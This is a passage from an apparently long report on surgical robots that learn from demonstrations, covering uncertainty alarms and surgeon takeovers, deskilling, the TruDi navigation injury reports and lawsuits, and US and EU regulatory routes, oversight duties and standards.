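With this check, the robot completed the needle task in 12 of 20 trials, up from 11, and cut a piece from a tissue phantom in 16, up from 11. The gain in cutting is encouraging, but a gap that size would arise by chance about one time in six. In another test with ten runs per task, the check led to one more success in cutting than the best fixed chunk length and made no difference to the final needle step. Some of the benefit may therefore come just from using shorter chunks.

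Su and colleagues call the check a safety gate, but it never alerts a person, and they don't report how often it fired needlessly or didn't fire before a failure. It is bound to do both. Two predictions may differ because the instrument can safely pass a vessel on either side. They may also agree on the wrong tube, because the check measures how sensitive the model is to noise, not whether its predictions are correct.

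When errors are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous error in one step out of 100, and an alarm catches 90% of these errors but also sounds in 5% of the good steps. In 1,000 steps it sounds about 58 times, and only nine of those are real. A surgeon who finds nothing wrong five times out of six will soon start to dismiss the alarm. A surgeon who relies on the alarm, on the other hand, stops watching, so an error it misses may go further than it would have with no alarm at all.

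The robot should ask the surgeon whenever the probability of error exceeds a threshold of c/h, where c is the burden of an interruption and h is the harm it could prevent. A surgeon who considers a cut bile duct 10,000 times as bad as a short pause would want the robot to ask at any risk above 0.01%. No current policy can estimate its own risk that finely, so the robot should always ask before a cut that risks this injury. It should almost never ask before a grasp that it can repeat.

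The request must also come early enough for the surgeon to react. In road tests for *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars issued takeover requests about half a second before they left the lane, while the average reaction time was 2.7 seconds. A divergence check has a similar limit because it can't detect a problem beyond the end of the chunk. A chunk of 25 steps lasts 0.8 seconds at the recordings' rate of 30 steps per second. A surgical robot should therefore stop before requesting help. It can usually stop more safely than a car on a motorway, except when tissue is bleeding or moving against the instrument.

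### Losing the skill to intervene

A surgeon who takes over needs to be able to do the operation, and probably a difficult version of it. The most discussed evidence that AI can erode such skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software marks possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared 795 examinations by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 that the doctors performed without it in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones.

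A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study didn't randomise doctors' exposure to AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. Doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies would also be unlikely to lose the skill within three months. They may instead have grown used to the marks on the screen and searched less carefully without them, which would be just as bad in a surgeon who has to notice a robot's error.

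Those doctors still handled the instrument themselves. A policy that performs the surgery would also take away surgeons' manual practice, and nobody has measured how that affects them.

Trainees have more to lose, because they have not yet learned the skills. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019), based on two years of fieldwork in teaching hospitals, describes how teleoperated robots have already reduced trainees' practice. Open surgery needs more than one pair of hands, so the trainee always takes part. At a robot's console, one surgeon can control every instrument, and the trainee mostly watches. The few trainees who became good at robotic surgery had often specialised early, rehearsed on simulators and with videos, or found places to operate with little supervision.

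Learned policies tend to start with the simple, repetitive tasks from which trainees learn. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that following a suture is one such task, and say the robot should take over repetitive work without removing assistants' supervised training. A hospital that buys the robot because it is short of assistants may not preserve that training. It could set aside a share of routine operations for people to do by hand, and have surgeons rehearse takeovers on phantoms, using policies that engineers have deliberately made faulty.

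### How surgeons supervise trainees

Senior surgeons already supervise trainees who make mistakes while operating on patients. *A Theory-Based Model for Teaching and Assessing Residents in the Operating Room* (DaRosa, Zwischenberger and colleagues, 2013) describes four stages of this supervision. In the first, the senior surgeon operates and explains. The trainee then operates with active guidance, later with an experienced assistant who mostly follows, and finally with the senior surgeon only watching. The same trainee can be at the last stage for closing the skin and at the first for dissecting around the bile duct.

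On robots with two consoles, an instructor can take over the instruments quickly because the trainee doesn't have to move aside, but the second console doesn't help the instructor notice an error sooner. *Ensuring communication redundancy and establishing a telementoring system for robotic telesurgery* describes gallbladder removals in which an instructor could take over from another site. The procedures averaged 0.42 errors with the instructor and 0.92 without, and they took slightly longer with the instructor once the instructor's own time was included, but neither difference was statistically significant.

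It is sensible to widen a policy's independence task by task, as with a trainee surgeon. A policy might hold tissue unsupervised long before anyone let it cut without a pause. But trainees give a senior surgeon warnings that a policy doesn't. They slow down when they are unsure, ask questions, and make mistakes that their teacher remembers making. A policy may continue at full speed in an unfamiliar situation.

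Past success is also a weaker guide to how a policy will perform than to how a trainee will. A trainee who has learned to handle thin tissue in one operation will carry some of that skill into the next, whereas a policy's success on ordinary anatomy is little evidence of how it will handle an artery that branches early. One advantage of policies is that many hospitals can run identical copies, pool their results, and reach in weeks the hundreds of cases needed to rule out a failure rate of 1%. But that record applies to only one version of the software, so when engineers retrain the policy, the surgeon is again supervising a system without a track record.

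## TruDi: injury reports about AI navigation with the surgeon in full control

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head during sinus surgery. The surgeon makes every movement, but may rely on the display to guide them. Acclarent, the American company that sells the system, added machine learning in 2021. The FDA has since received far more reports of malfunctions and injuries than before, though nobody has established whether the machine learning caused any of them.

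### How TruDi locates an instrument

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the skull, close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. Surgeons reach them through the nose with an endoscope and thin instruments. The endoscope does not show what lies behind bone, so surgeons may also use navigation, which marks the instrument's position on an earlier scan.

Innolitics reproduces the summary that Acclarent and the device company Biosense Webster submitted to the FDA for a 2023 version of TruDi. According to the summary, a pad generates a magnetic field that induces a current in a sensor in the instrument's tip, and software calculates the tip's position from that current. The surgeon uses a probe to match the patient's face to the scan, the same registration step that bone-milling robots need. A tracker on the forehead corrects for head movements. The screen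 shows the tip as an icon on the scan and updates it ten times a second.

TruDi's specification allows a typical error of 2 millimetres, and the error averaged 1.2 millimetres in a simulated procedure. But the bone between the carotid artery and the sphenoid sinus, deep in the skull, can be less than a millimetre thick. Even when TruDi works as specified, it can't reliably show which side of that bone the instrument's tip is on.

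Acclarent (2021) added two functions that use machine learning. TruSeg labels anatomical structures on the scan and can warn the surgeon when an instrument gets close to one. For TruPath, the surgeon picks two points and the software calculates the shortest route between them that doesn't cross bone. Neither function calculates where the instrument's tip is, so an error in the machine learning would most likely appear as a wrong label, a missing warning or a bad route. If the icon is in the wrong place, the cause is more likely to be the magnetic tracking, the registration or another part of the software.

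### Eight reports before the change, at least 100 after

Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) reprints a Reuters investigation of these reports. In TruDi's first three years or so on the market, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. After the change, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025.

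In most of the injury reports, TruDi allegedly showed the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument. Cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, reportedly leaked from one patient's nose. In another case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients reportedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. The FDA has not confirmed any of these reports.

Both stroke patients sued in Texas. In June 2022, Erin Ralph's surgeon inflated a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" the surgeon, who injured a carotid artery. Donna Fernihough alleges that one of her carotid arteries was damaged during the same kind of operation in May 2023 and that she had a stroke that day. She also alleges that Acclarent rushed the new technology to market and aimed for only 80% accuracy in part of it. Reuters could not verify the allegations,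 and a court order keeps some of the supporting documents secret.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent measured. An 80% overlap between the software's outline of a small structure and an expert's could be respectable, but one wrong label in five would be alarming.

The same surgeon performed both operations. He had also been a consultant to Acclarent, which paid him more than $550,000 between 2014 and 2024, including at least $135,000 for work related to TruDi. The two strokes are weaker evidence against the device than strokes under different surgeons would be, because his technique could have caused both. He may also simply have used TruDi more often than most surgeons.

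Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. According to Integra, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the AI contributed to either stroke. Before suing, Ralph asked to question Acclarent under oath, and a trial judge agreed. An appeals court reversed that order in June 2024, holding that she had not shown why the benefit of the questioning would outweigh the burden on the company (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). The court did not decide whether TruDi was defective. Both lawsuits were ongoing in February 2026. That month, a federal judge in Fort Worth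 urged the two sides in a case about AI-guided surgery to resolve an evidence dispute themselves (Mealey's, 2026, *Parties In AI Surgery Error Suit Should Cure Discovery Dispute, Judge Warns*). The description fits Fernihough's case.

### Do more reports mean a worse device?

The number of reports, R, depends on three quantities:

R = N × p × r

The number of injury reports depends on how many operations are performed, how likely something reportable is to go wrong in each one, and what share of those events someone reports. A worse device increases the second factor. The FDA's database contains only the number of reports, so a rise from 8 to 100 could come from any of the three.

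The number of operations, N, almost certainly grew. Surgeons first used TruDi in the United States in April 2018, according to Hearing Review, so the earlier period includes the months when hardly any hospital had one. If use grew from zero at a steady pace until November 2025, the cumulative number of operations would rise with the square of the time since launch. TruDi gained machine learning about 3.5 years after launch, and the count of reports ended at about 7.6 years, so the later period would contain (7.6² − 3.5²)/3.5² ≈ 3.7 times as many operations as the earlier one. With no change in the device or in reporting habits, the FDA would have received about 30 reports in the later period.

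That leaves a factor of a little over three to explain. More frequent reporting could account for some of it. In September 2023, Acclarent wrote to customers about a fault and asked them to report any problems with the affected instruments. Lawsuits also give patients and hospitals a reason to file reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The law firm Morgan & Morgan has advertised for TruDi patients, but its page *Dangerous Medical Device Recall* refers to October 2025, so it probably came too late to explain many of the reports. Publicity from the Reuters investigation came even later.

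Malfunctions can also go unreported. A surgeon who never discovers that the icon was in the wrong place may blame the injury on difficult anatomy.

The share of reports that involve an injury was one in eight before the change and roughly one in ten afterwards. This share would stay about the same if surgeons simply used TruDi more, but also if TruDi malfunctioned more often in the same ways as before. A single injury in the earlier period is too few to distinguish between these explanations.

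There is better evidence that a software change made TruDi worse for some operations. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a curette, a scraping instrument. One version of the software showed the curette's tip in the wrong place on the screen. The recall notice lists a leak of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the base of the skull among the possible consequences, both of which appear in the injury reports. The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and does not mention machine learning, which may not have been involved. The recall covered 141 units and was still open in September 2026.

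This fault doesn't explain the two strokes, since those operations used balloons. But it shows that TruDi could have become less safe after 2021 even if its machine learning worked perfectly. Its displays had also been wrong before machine learning was added. FDA (2020) describes a recall that began in March 2019 because poor calibration made the screen show the tips of some suction instruments pointing in the wrong direction.

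### Data that would settle it

To find out whether the machine learning made TruDi less safe, researchers would need

- the number of operations with each version of the software, including the ones in which nothing went wrong;
- a record of whether the surgeon had TruSeg or TruPath switched on;
- the scan, the labels and the recorded path of the instrument for each reported injury;
- the same figures for navigation systems without machine learning over the same years.

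The last item would help to separate a fault in TruDi from a general rise in reporting.

Serious injuries are too rare for a small study to show whether the machine learning makes them more common. If one operation in 1,000 caused a serious injury, researchers would need about 23,500 operations with the machine learning and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Measuring the display's errors directly would be much quicker. A surgeon can touch a visible bony landmark in every operation and record how far away the icon appears, and a few hundred measurements would reveal an average shift of a millimetre. Experts could also check the software's labels on a few hundred scans.

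Individual cases are easier to resolve when the device keeps its data. Medtronic's AI heart monitors were the subject of at least 16 reports of missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. The company told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one missed event. That is the manufacturer's own finding, and it declined to explain fully what went wrong in each incident, but it did have recordings to review. TruDi's 2023 summary lists patient data archiving as "not supported" in the previous version and as new in version 3, which the FDA cleared in July 2023. Ralph and Fernihough had their operations before then, so it may no longer be possible to reconstruct what their surgeon saw on the screen.

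### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Reuters also found that the FDA received at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on its list of products that use AI. At least 115 of them (8%) mention a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The others may involve anything from a broken cable to a user's mistake, so the total number of reports is a poor measure of how often AI fails.

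Recall studies avoid some of the problems with unconfirmed reports, because a company has to acknowledge a fault before it recalls a product. In August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a study in *JAMA Health Forum* that linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. 43% of the recalls came within a year of the device's authorisation. Reuters reports that this was about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

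The result suggests that companies release some of these devices before finding faults that soon show up in normal use. It doesn't show that AI caused the faults, since an AI-enabled device also has ordinary software, sensors and a power supply. A recall also doesn't mean that anyone was hurt or that the product left the market. In the 2023 TruDi recall, Acclarent told customers to keep their curettes and wait for a software update.

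The 43% is a share of recalls, so it doesn't measure how often companies recall AI devices. It may also look high partly because these devices are new. The FDA has authorised twice as many of them as it had by the end of 2022, and a device on the market for only a year can't yet have had a late recall. If recalls were equally likely in each of the first five years, 20% of recalls among devices followed for five years would come in the first year, compared with 50% among devices followed for two years. A fair comparison would match each AI device with an ordinary one of the same type and age.

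### Wrong information in skilled hands

TruDi barely registers on the autonomy scale, because the surgeon chooses and makes every movement. Yet full control does not protect the patient from a wrong display. If the icon is off by an error e, then

displayed position = true position + e

If a surgeon steers until the icon reaches the target, the real tip ends up at the target minus e. If e is 5 millimetres, the tip will be 5 millimetres from where it should be, however skilled the surgeon is. A steadier hand doesn't help, because the surgeon is already moving the instrument as intended.

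Ralph's lawyer told the trial court that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". No court has tested this claim. If it is true, the surgeon could have stopped at any moment but saw no reason to.

The surgeon needs a second source of information that doesn't share the first one's errors. TruSeg's proximity warnings are a poor check on the tracking, because the software uses the tracked position to work out how close the instrument is to an artery. If the icon shows the instrument 5 millimetres too far from the artery, the warning comes 5 millimetres too late, and its absence falsely reassures the surgeon. An X-ray during the operation is a better check, as is the endoscope when a known landmark is in view. The surgeon can check the labels against the original scan.

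The check also has to detect the problem before it does harm. During Ralph's operation, a separate company monitored her nerve signals, and her lawyer told the court that this equipment seemed to have worked properly. Such monitoring is independent of the navigation, but it measures nerve function, so it may detect an injury only after the nervous system has been affected.

If the display is dangerously wrong in one operation out of 200, an independent check that catches 90% of these errors would leave one undetected in every 2,000 operations. A check that relies on the same faulty position would leave the rate at one in 200. Like a robot's pause before a cut, checking takes time, so it is most worthwhile just before a step that can't be undone, such as inflating a balloon near an artery.

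Surgeons who supervise a learned policy need the same kind of independence. Kim and colleagues found that the dVRK's calculated instrument positions can be off by up to five centimetres. Suppose engineers used those positions both to draw a forbidden zone on the surgeon's screen and to stop the robot at its edge. The instrument could then be inside the zone while the screen showed it outside, and the governor would not stop it.

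## What regulators would require of a robot that learned from surgeons

Suppose a company wants to sell a robot that does what SRT-H did on dead pigs. A surgeon exposes the cystic duct and artery and then starts the robot, which places six clips and makes two cuts under a policy trained on recordings. The company builds it on a teleoperated robot already on the market, adds a governor, and lets the surgeon take over at any time. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a separate legal category for surgical robots that act by themselves, so the company would have to follow the general rules for medical devices and, in Europe, a law on AI as well.

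### The first human trial

In the United States, the company first needs an investigational device exemption, which lets it test an unapproved device on people under the conditions in Part 812 of the federal device regulations. A robot that could cut the wrong duct poses a "significant risk" under these rules, so both the FDA and each hospital's ethics board have to agree before the trial can begin. The company submits the results of its earlier tests, a plan for the trial, an analysis of the risks and the consent form. If the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, it is treated as having agreed.

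The published experiments would be weak support for an application. SRT-H's eight gallbladders came from dead animals, and the rabbit policy removed a different organ with different robot arms. The FDA would probably want operations on live pigs, with the animals kept alive long enough for a bile leak to show. The company must also state whether its animal studies followed Good Laboratory Practice, a set of federal rules on record-keeping and quality checks, and explain any departure. University experiments often don't follow these rules, so the company might have to repeat the experiments.

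The FDA also allows an "early feasibility study", usually with fewer than ten patients at first, while the design can still change. Nine operations without an injury would be compatible with an injury rate of up to 28%, so such a study can't show that the robot is safe. It is meant to find problems that animal tests didn't reveal. If the device causes a patient unexpected, serious harm, the surgeon running the trial has ten working days to tell the company and the ethics board. The company then has another ten working days to report its own evaluation to the FDA.

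In Europe, a trial of an invasive device like this one needs authorisation from the national regulator and a favourable opinion from an ethics committee. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the AI Act, now also lets companies test high-risk AI for medical devices in real-world conditions, but they must still comply with the device rules.

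### Three routes to the US market

According to Lee and colleagues, the FDA regulates all surgical robots as Class II devices, its middle risk category. The precedent was AESOP, an arm for positioning the endoscope that the agency cleared in 1993. The company could try three routes.

| Route | What the company has to show | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The robot is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a similar device already on the market | Laboratory and animal tests, with patient data if these leave questions open |
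| De Novo classification | No suitable predicate exists, but general rules and special controls are enough to make a new type of device safe and effective | Similar tests, often with a clinical trial |
| Premarket approval | The robot itself is safe and effective, with no comparison to a predicate | Clinical trials and an inspection of the factory |

The 510(k) route would be the quickest, but it requires a predicate. By law, the new robot must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, that technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

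The company could argue that its robot has the same arms and instruments as the teleoperated version, performs the same operation and has a surgeon present throughout. It could also point to the TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon watches and came to market through a 510(k). A robot can evidently take this route even if a surgeon doesn't control it continuously.

I would not expect the FDA to accept a teleoperated robot as the predicate.

 

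The da Vinci is cleared to help a surgeon control endoscopic instruments accurately, while the new robot controls them itself. The new robot also raises the question of whether the machine can recognise a cystic duct, which doesn't arise with a teleoperated robot because the surgeon does that. The TSolution One is a poor predicate because its purpose is to prepare bone. The company can't take the purpose from the da Vinci and the automatic cutting from the TSolution One, because the FDA's 2014 guidance on 510(k) submissions rejects such a "split predicate".

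De Novo is therefore the most likely route for the first robot of this kind. The FDA used it in 2017 for the AquaBeam, the water-jet robot for the prostate. The agency would write special controls for the new type of device. These might include tests on live tissue, a clinical trial, training for surgeons and a pause before every cut. If the agency concluded that these controls were not enough, the robot would fall into Class III, the highest-risk category, and need premarket approval.

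Khanna and colleagues suggest Class III for robots with higher levels of autonomy. Lee and colleagues warn that this would take much more time and money, which could shut out small companies and leave specialties with small markets underserved. The clip-and-cut robot is at about level 2, so a rule based on autonomy alone might not place it in Class III, even though a wrong cut could permanently injure a patient. It would be better to base the class on how severe the worst error could be and whether anyone could undo it.

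Whichever route applies, the size of the trial matters more than what it is called. Surgeons injure the bile duct in very roughly three of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, the robot would need to complete about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury. A trial with 100 patients could reveal frequent bleeding or long delays, but it would probably include no bile duct injuries even if the robot caused them twice as often as surgeons do.

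### How small steps add up

Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the new robot can serve as a predicate for later ones. Lee and colleagues warn of "predicate creep", in which small changes, each cleared by comparison with an earlier device, lead to a very different and more complex device.

A company might first get clearance for a teleoperated robot that moves its own camera, then one that also holds tissue aside, then one that closes a clip where the surgeon has marked the duct, and finally one that chooses where to put the clip itself. Each version looks much like the one before, but over the series the surgeon goes from making every decision about the duct to making hardly any.

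Safety can also decline step by step. Suppose each new robot causes 10% more injuries than its predicate, a difference too small for a typical test to detect. After seven generations, the injury rate would be

1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

times the original, or nearly double. This is a worst case, since most new versions are probably no worse than the old ones and some are better. The FDA can also refuse a comparison when a change raises new questions. But it has to notice that the change is important, and a company has every reason to present it as a minor one. Comparing each new robot with the original device, or with current surgery by hand, would prevent the losses from accumulating unseen.

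Lee and colleagues ask whether a robot without machine learning, or a purely software device, should be allowed to serve as the predicate for a robot that learns. Neither should usually be allowed when the learned policy moves the instruments, because the older device provides no evidence about the errors that matter most.

### What the FDA has published on robots and AI

In September 2026, the FDA released a 50-page draft on what companies should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. Its subjects include latency, the control of instrument motion and position, software, clinical data, labelling and training (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*). The draft applies to all types of robotic systems, including those for heart procedures (Fornell, 2026, *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots*). Engineers can measure latency and position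 errors without running the learned policy, so the requirements for software and clinical data would matter most for a robot that learned from surgeons.

Industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements and to address questions about animal tests and evaluation in simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a society for specialists in regulation. Simulation could save many animals, but the video simulators that researchers have compared with real robots overestimated how often policies succeed. The FDA could reasonably accept simulated results for choosing which situations to test on tissue, but not as a replacement for those tests.

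The FDA is still gathering views on autonomy. On 2 and 3 December 2026, it held a workshop on robots that act autonomously or that surgeons operate remotely. According to the notice, *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (FDA, 2026), the aim was to exchange ideas to support the evaluation of benefits and risks. The FDA's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year also include guidance on AI and surgical robots (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Searches for these documents may need both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence", because federal agencies are replacing the first term with the second under an executive order, and both appear on the FDA website.

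A separate draft from January 2025 covers what to submit for a device with AI in its software and how to design, deploy and maintain it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). One of the main issues is whether the data represent the patients on whom doctors will use the device. A company that trained its policy on recordings like SRT-H's would have to disclose that two people made them all and that about a tenth of the gallbladders were excluded.

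A surgical robot's policy may be built on another company's model, and that company may later change the model. GR00T-H, for example, started from a general robot model by NVIDIA. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the paper notes that the developer of an underlying model may change it without the device maker initiating the change. The FDA asked for comments on a voluntary scheme in which model developers would give it confidential information for use in reviews. The device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe. For a surgical robot, the simplest protection is to store a fixed copy of the model and never update it automatically.

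### Retraining after clearance

The company will want to retrain its policy as it collects more demonstrations. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety requires a new submission. But since 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

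The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI in December 2024. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* describes that version as largely consistent with the 2023 draft. The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding, so a company may propose a different approach that meets the law's requirements.

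Retraining on new demonstrations fits this scheme in principle. The company could promise to keep the same network, cameras, instruments, task and type of patient, and to change only the training data. It could not use the plan to extend the robot to hernia surgery, because that would change the intended use. Including patients whose artery branches early should also require a new submission, because the original tests excluded them.

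The difficulty is testing the retrained policy. A company that sells tumour-detection software can run each new version on the same stored scans and count the errors. Developers can't test a surgical policy this way with stored recordings, as the rabbit project showed.

The plan would therefore have to specify tests in which the new policy controls the instruments. If each update had to achieve the 299 consecutive successes needed to rule out a failure rate above 1%, four updates a year would use about 1,200 gallbladders. A company could reduce this number by testing mainly the situations that the new data were meant to improve, but it would then have weaker evidence that performance had not worsened in other situations.

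A reasonable plan would allow perhaps one update a year, set the number of tests and the pass mark beforehand, and release the new version to a few hospitals first. It would also keep the old version ready in case the new one did worse. A robot that kept learning on its own in each hospital would be much harder to fit into such a plan, since robots in different hospitals would soon have different policies, most of them untested.

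The law includes one protection against predicate creep here. If a company uses this robot as the predicate for a later one, it must compare the later robot with the version the FDA cleared, not with a version changed under the plan.

### Reporting injuries and near misses

After the robot goes on sale, Part 803 of the federal regulations requires the manufacturer to report any death or serious injury that the device may have caused or contributed to. The manufacturer has 30 days from learning of the event, or five working days if it must act quickly to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days.

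The manufacturer also has to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, but hospitals do not. If a surgeon stops the clip applier just before it closes on the bile duct, the patient is unharmed and the company may never hear of it. These near misses would be far more common than injuries and would be the earliest sign that the robot's policy is dangerous.

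The FDA could close this gap by requiring, as a condition of sale, that the robot record every takeover, along with the video and the policy's predictions for the seconds before it. The company would have to review the recordings and publish the number of takeovers per 1,000 operations. The TruDi reports are hard to interpret partly because nobody has published the number of operations. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose a standard way to report adverse events in robotic surgery, which would also make different companies' figures comparable.

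European manufacturers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if a patient dies or unexpectedly gets seriously worse, and two if there is a serious threat to public health. The AI Act has its own reporting duty, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so manufacturers don't have to report the same injury twice.

### Two European laws for one robot

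The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. An independent organisation designated by a national authority, called a "notified body", checks the manufacturer's evidence for all but the simplest devices. In *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Coste, Barbot and Chevalier examined ten marketed surgical robots and found that all four teleoperated ones were in Class IIb. Software that drives a device is in the same class as the device, so the clip-and-cut policy would start in Class IIb.

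Rule 22 could move the robot up to Class III. The rule covers treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines how the device treats the patient, such as closed-loop systems and automated defibrillators. A notified body could say that a policy which identifies the duct and then cuts it fits this description. The company would reply that finding a tube in a camera image is not a diagnosis. Both readings are plausible, and the company would be wise to settle the question before it designs its trial.

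A device's class affects how much outsiders can learn about it. Manufacturers of Class III and implantable devices must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance, but makers of other Class IIb devices don't have to. Coste and colleagues regret that most surgical robots are therefore exempt. They also found that seven of the ten manufacturers did not explicitly mention AI or machine learning, and that only six of the 30 studies they analysed involved more than one centre.

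The AI Act applies on top of the device rules. It treats AI as high-risk if the AI is a product or a safety component of one, and if the product needs an outside assessment. The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that most medical devices with AI meet these conditions. In 2021, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch feared that healthcare robots would not count as high-risk, because the draft law's list of high-risk uses left out medicine. They overlooked that AI in these robots could also count as high-risk under the conditions for products.

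The 2026 amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency. AI whose failure would endanger health still counts, including AI that controls a robot as it cuts tissue. The European Union also changed the timetable.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws |
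| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties it will limit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start to apply to AI in medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

If the company sells at least one unit before 2 August 2028, it can generally continue to sell the same model without meeting the high-risk rules, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives it a reason to hurry to market and avoid changing the policy afterward. Retraining might count as a significant change, but the amendments set no threshold for how much. Like the American change plan, the AI Act lets a company make changes without a new assessment if it specified them in the original one. It isn't clear whether such changes would also preserve the exemption for older models.

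Parliament had proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law, as the industry wanted, but the final amendments kept both the device rules and the AI rules. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would still make the device rules the main framework, according to Taylor Wessing. A company planning for 2028 therefore has to prepare for both without knowing how many of the AI rules will remain.

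### What Article 14 requires of the surgeon's controls

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must match the risk, the level of autonomy and the setting. The 2026 amendments left the article unchanged, although the Commission may limit its application where device law already gives equal protection. Such a limit would be hard to justify for this robot, because the device rules cover usability and alarms but have no comparable article on overseeing AI.

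Under Article 14, the supervising person must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override what it does;
- stop it in a safe state.

A surgeon using the clip-and-cut robot would need to know which kinds of anatomy were missing from its training data and, to interpret its output, would need to see both a written instruction and where the cut will go. The company would also have to define a safe way for the robot to stop in each phase of the operation. If the robot freezes while pulling on the gallbladder, it may keep stretching the tissue, but if it releases its grip, a bleeding vessel could slip out of view.

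Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for intervening, so a company could install a stop button that surgeons can't reach before a cut is complete and argue that it has complied. But the requirement that oversight be effective supports a stricter reading, under which surgeons must be able to intervene in time. A pause before each cut would satisfy that reading far better than a stop button.

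Under Article 26, the hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that let an untrained surgeon supervise the robot would break the oversight requirement even if the robot worked perfectly.

### What the standards measure

Technical standards turn these general duties into tests and procedures. Companies may usually prove compliance another way, but following a recognised standard is easier.

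| Standard | What it covers | Its limit for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1 | Electrical, mechanical and other basic hazards of medical equipment | A robot can be electrically safe and still cut the wrong tube |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment | The manufacturer decides much of what counts as acceptable performance |
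| IEC 62304 | How a company plans, writes, tests and maintains software | It governs the process, while a policy's behaviour comes largely from its data |
| IEC 62366-1 | Whether people can use the device without dangerous mistakes | A short test may contain too few robot errors to measure supervision |
| ISO 14971 | How a company identifies, estimates and reduces risks | It sets no maximum injury rate |

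None of these standards sets a limit on how often a policy may misidentify a duct. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues quote IEC 80601-2-77's definition of a robotic surgical instrument as a device "intended to be manipulated by robotically-assisted surgical equipment". This definition describes the physical arrangement, so it would apply whether a surgeon or a policy chose the instrument's movements. The IEC's separate report on degrees of autonomy helps engineers describe who does what, but it doesn't set a minimum level of performance either.

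The AI Act will have its own "harmonised" standards, and companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Until the rest are published, the company would have to work out for itself how to demonstrate accuracy and effective oversight, and then persuade the notified body.

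### Who is liable when a supervised robot errs

Suppose the robot cuts the bile duct, and the patient needs a second operation and sues. The surgeon is liable if a reasonably competent surgeon would have acted differently, for example by not starting the robot on an inflamed gallbladder. The hospital may be liable for its employees' mistakes and for its own failure to train staff or maintain the robot. The manufacturer may be liable if the robot was defective or its warnings were inadequate.

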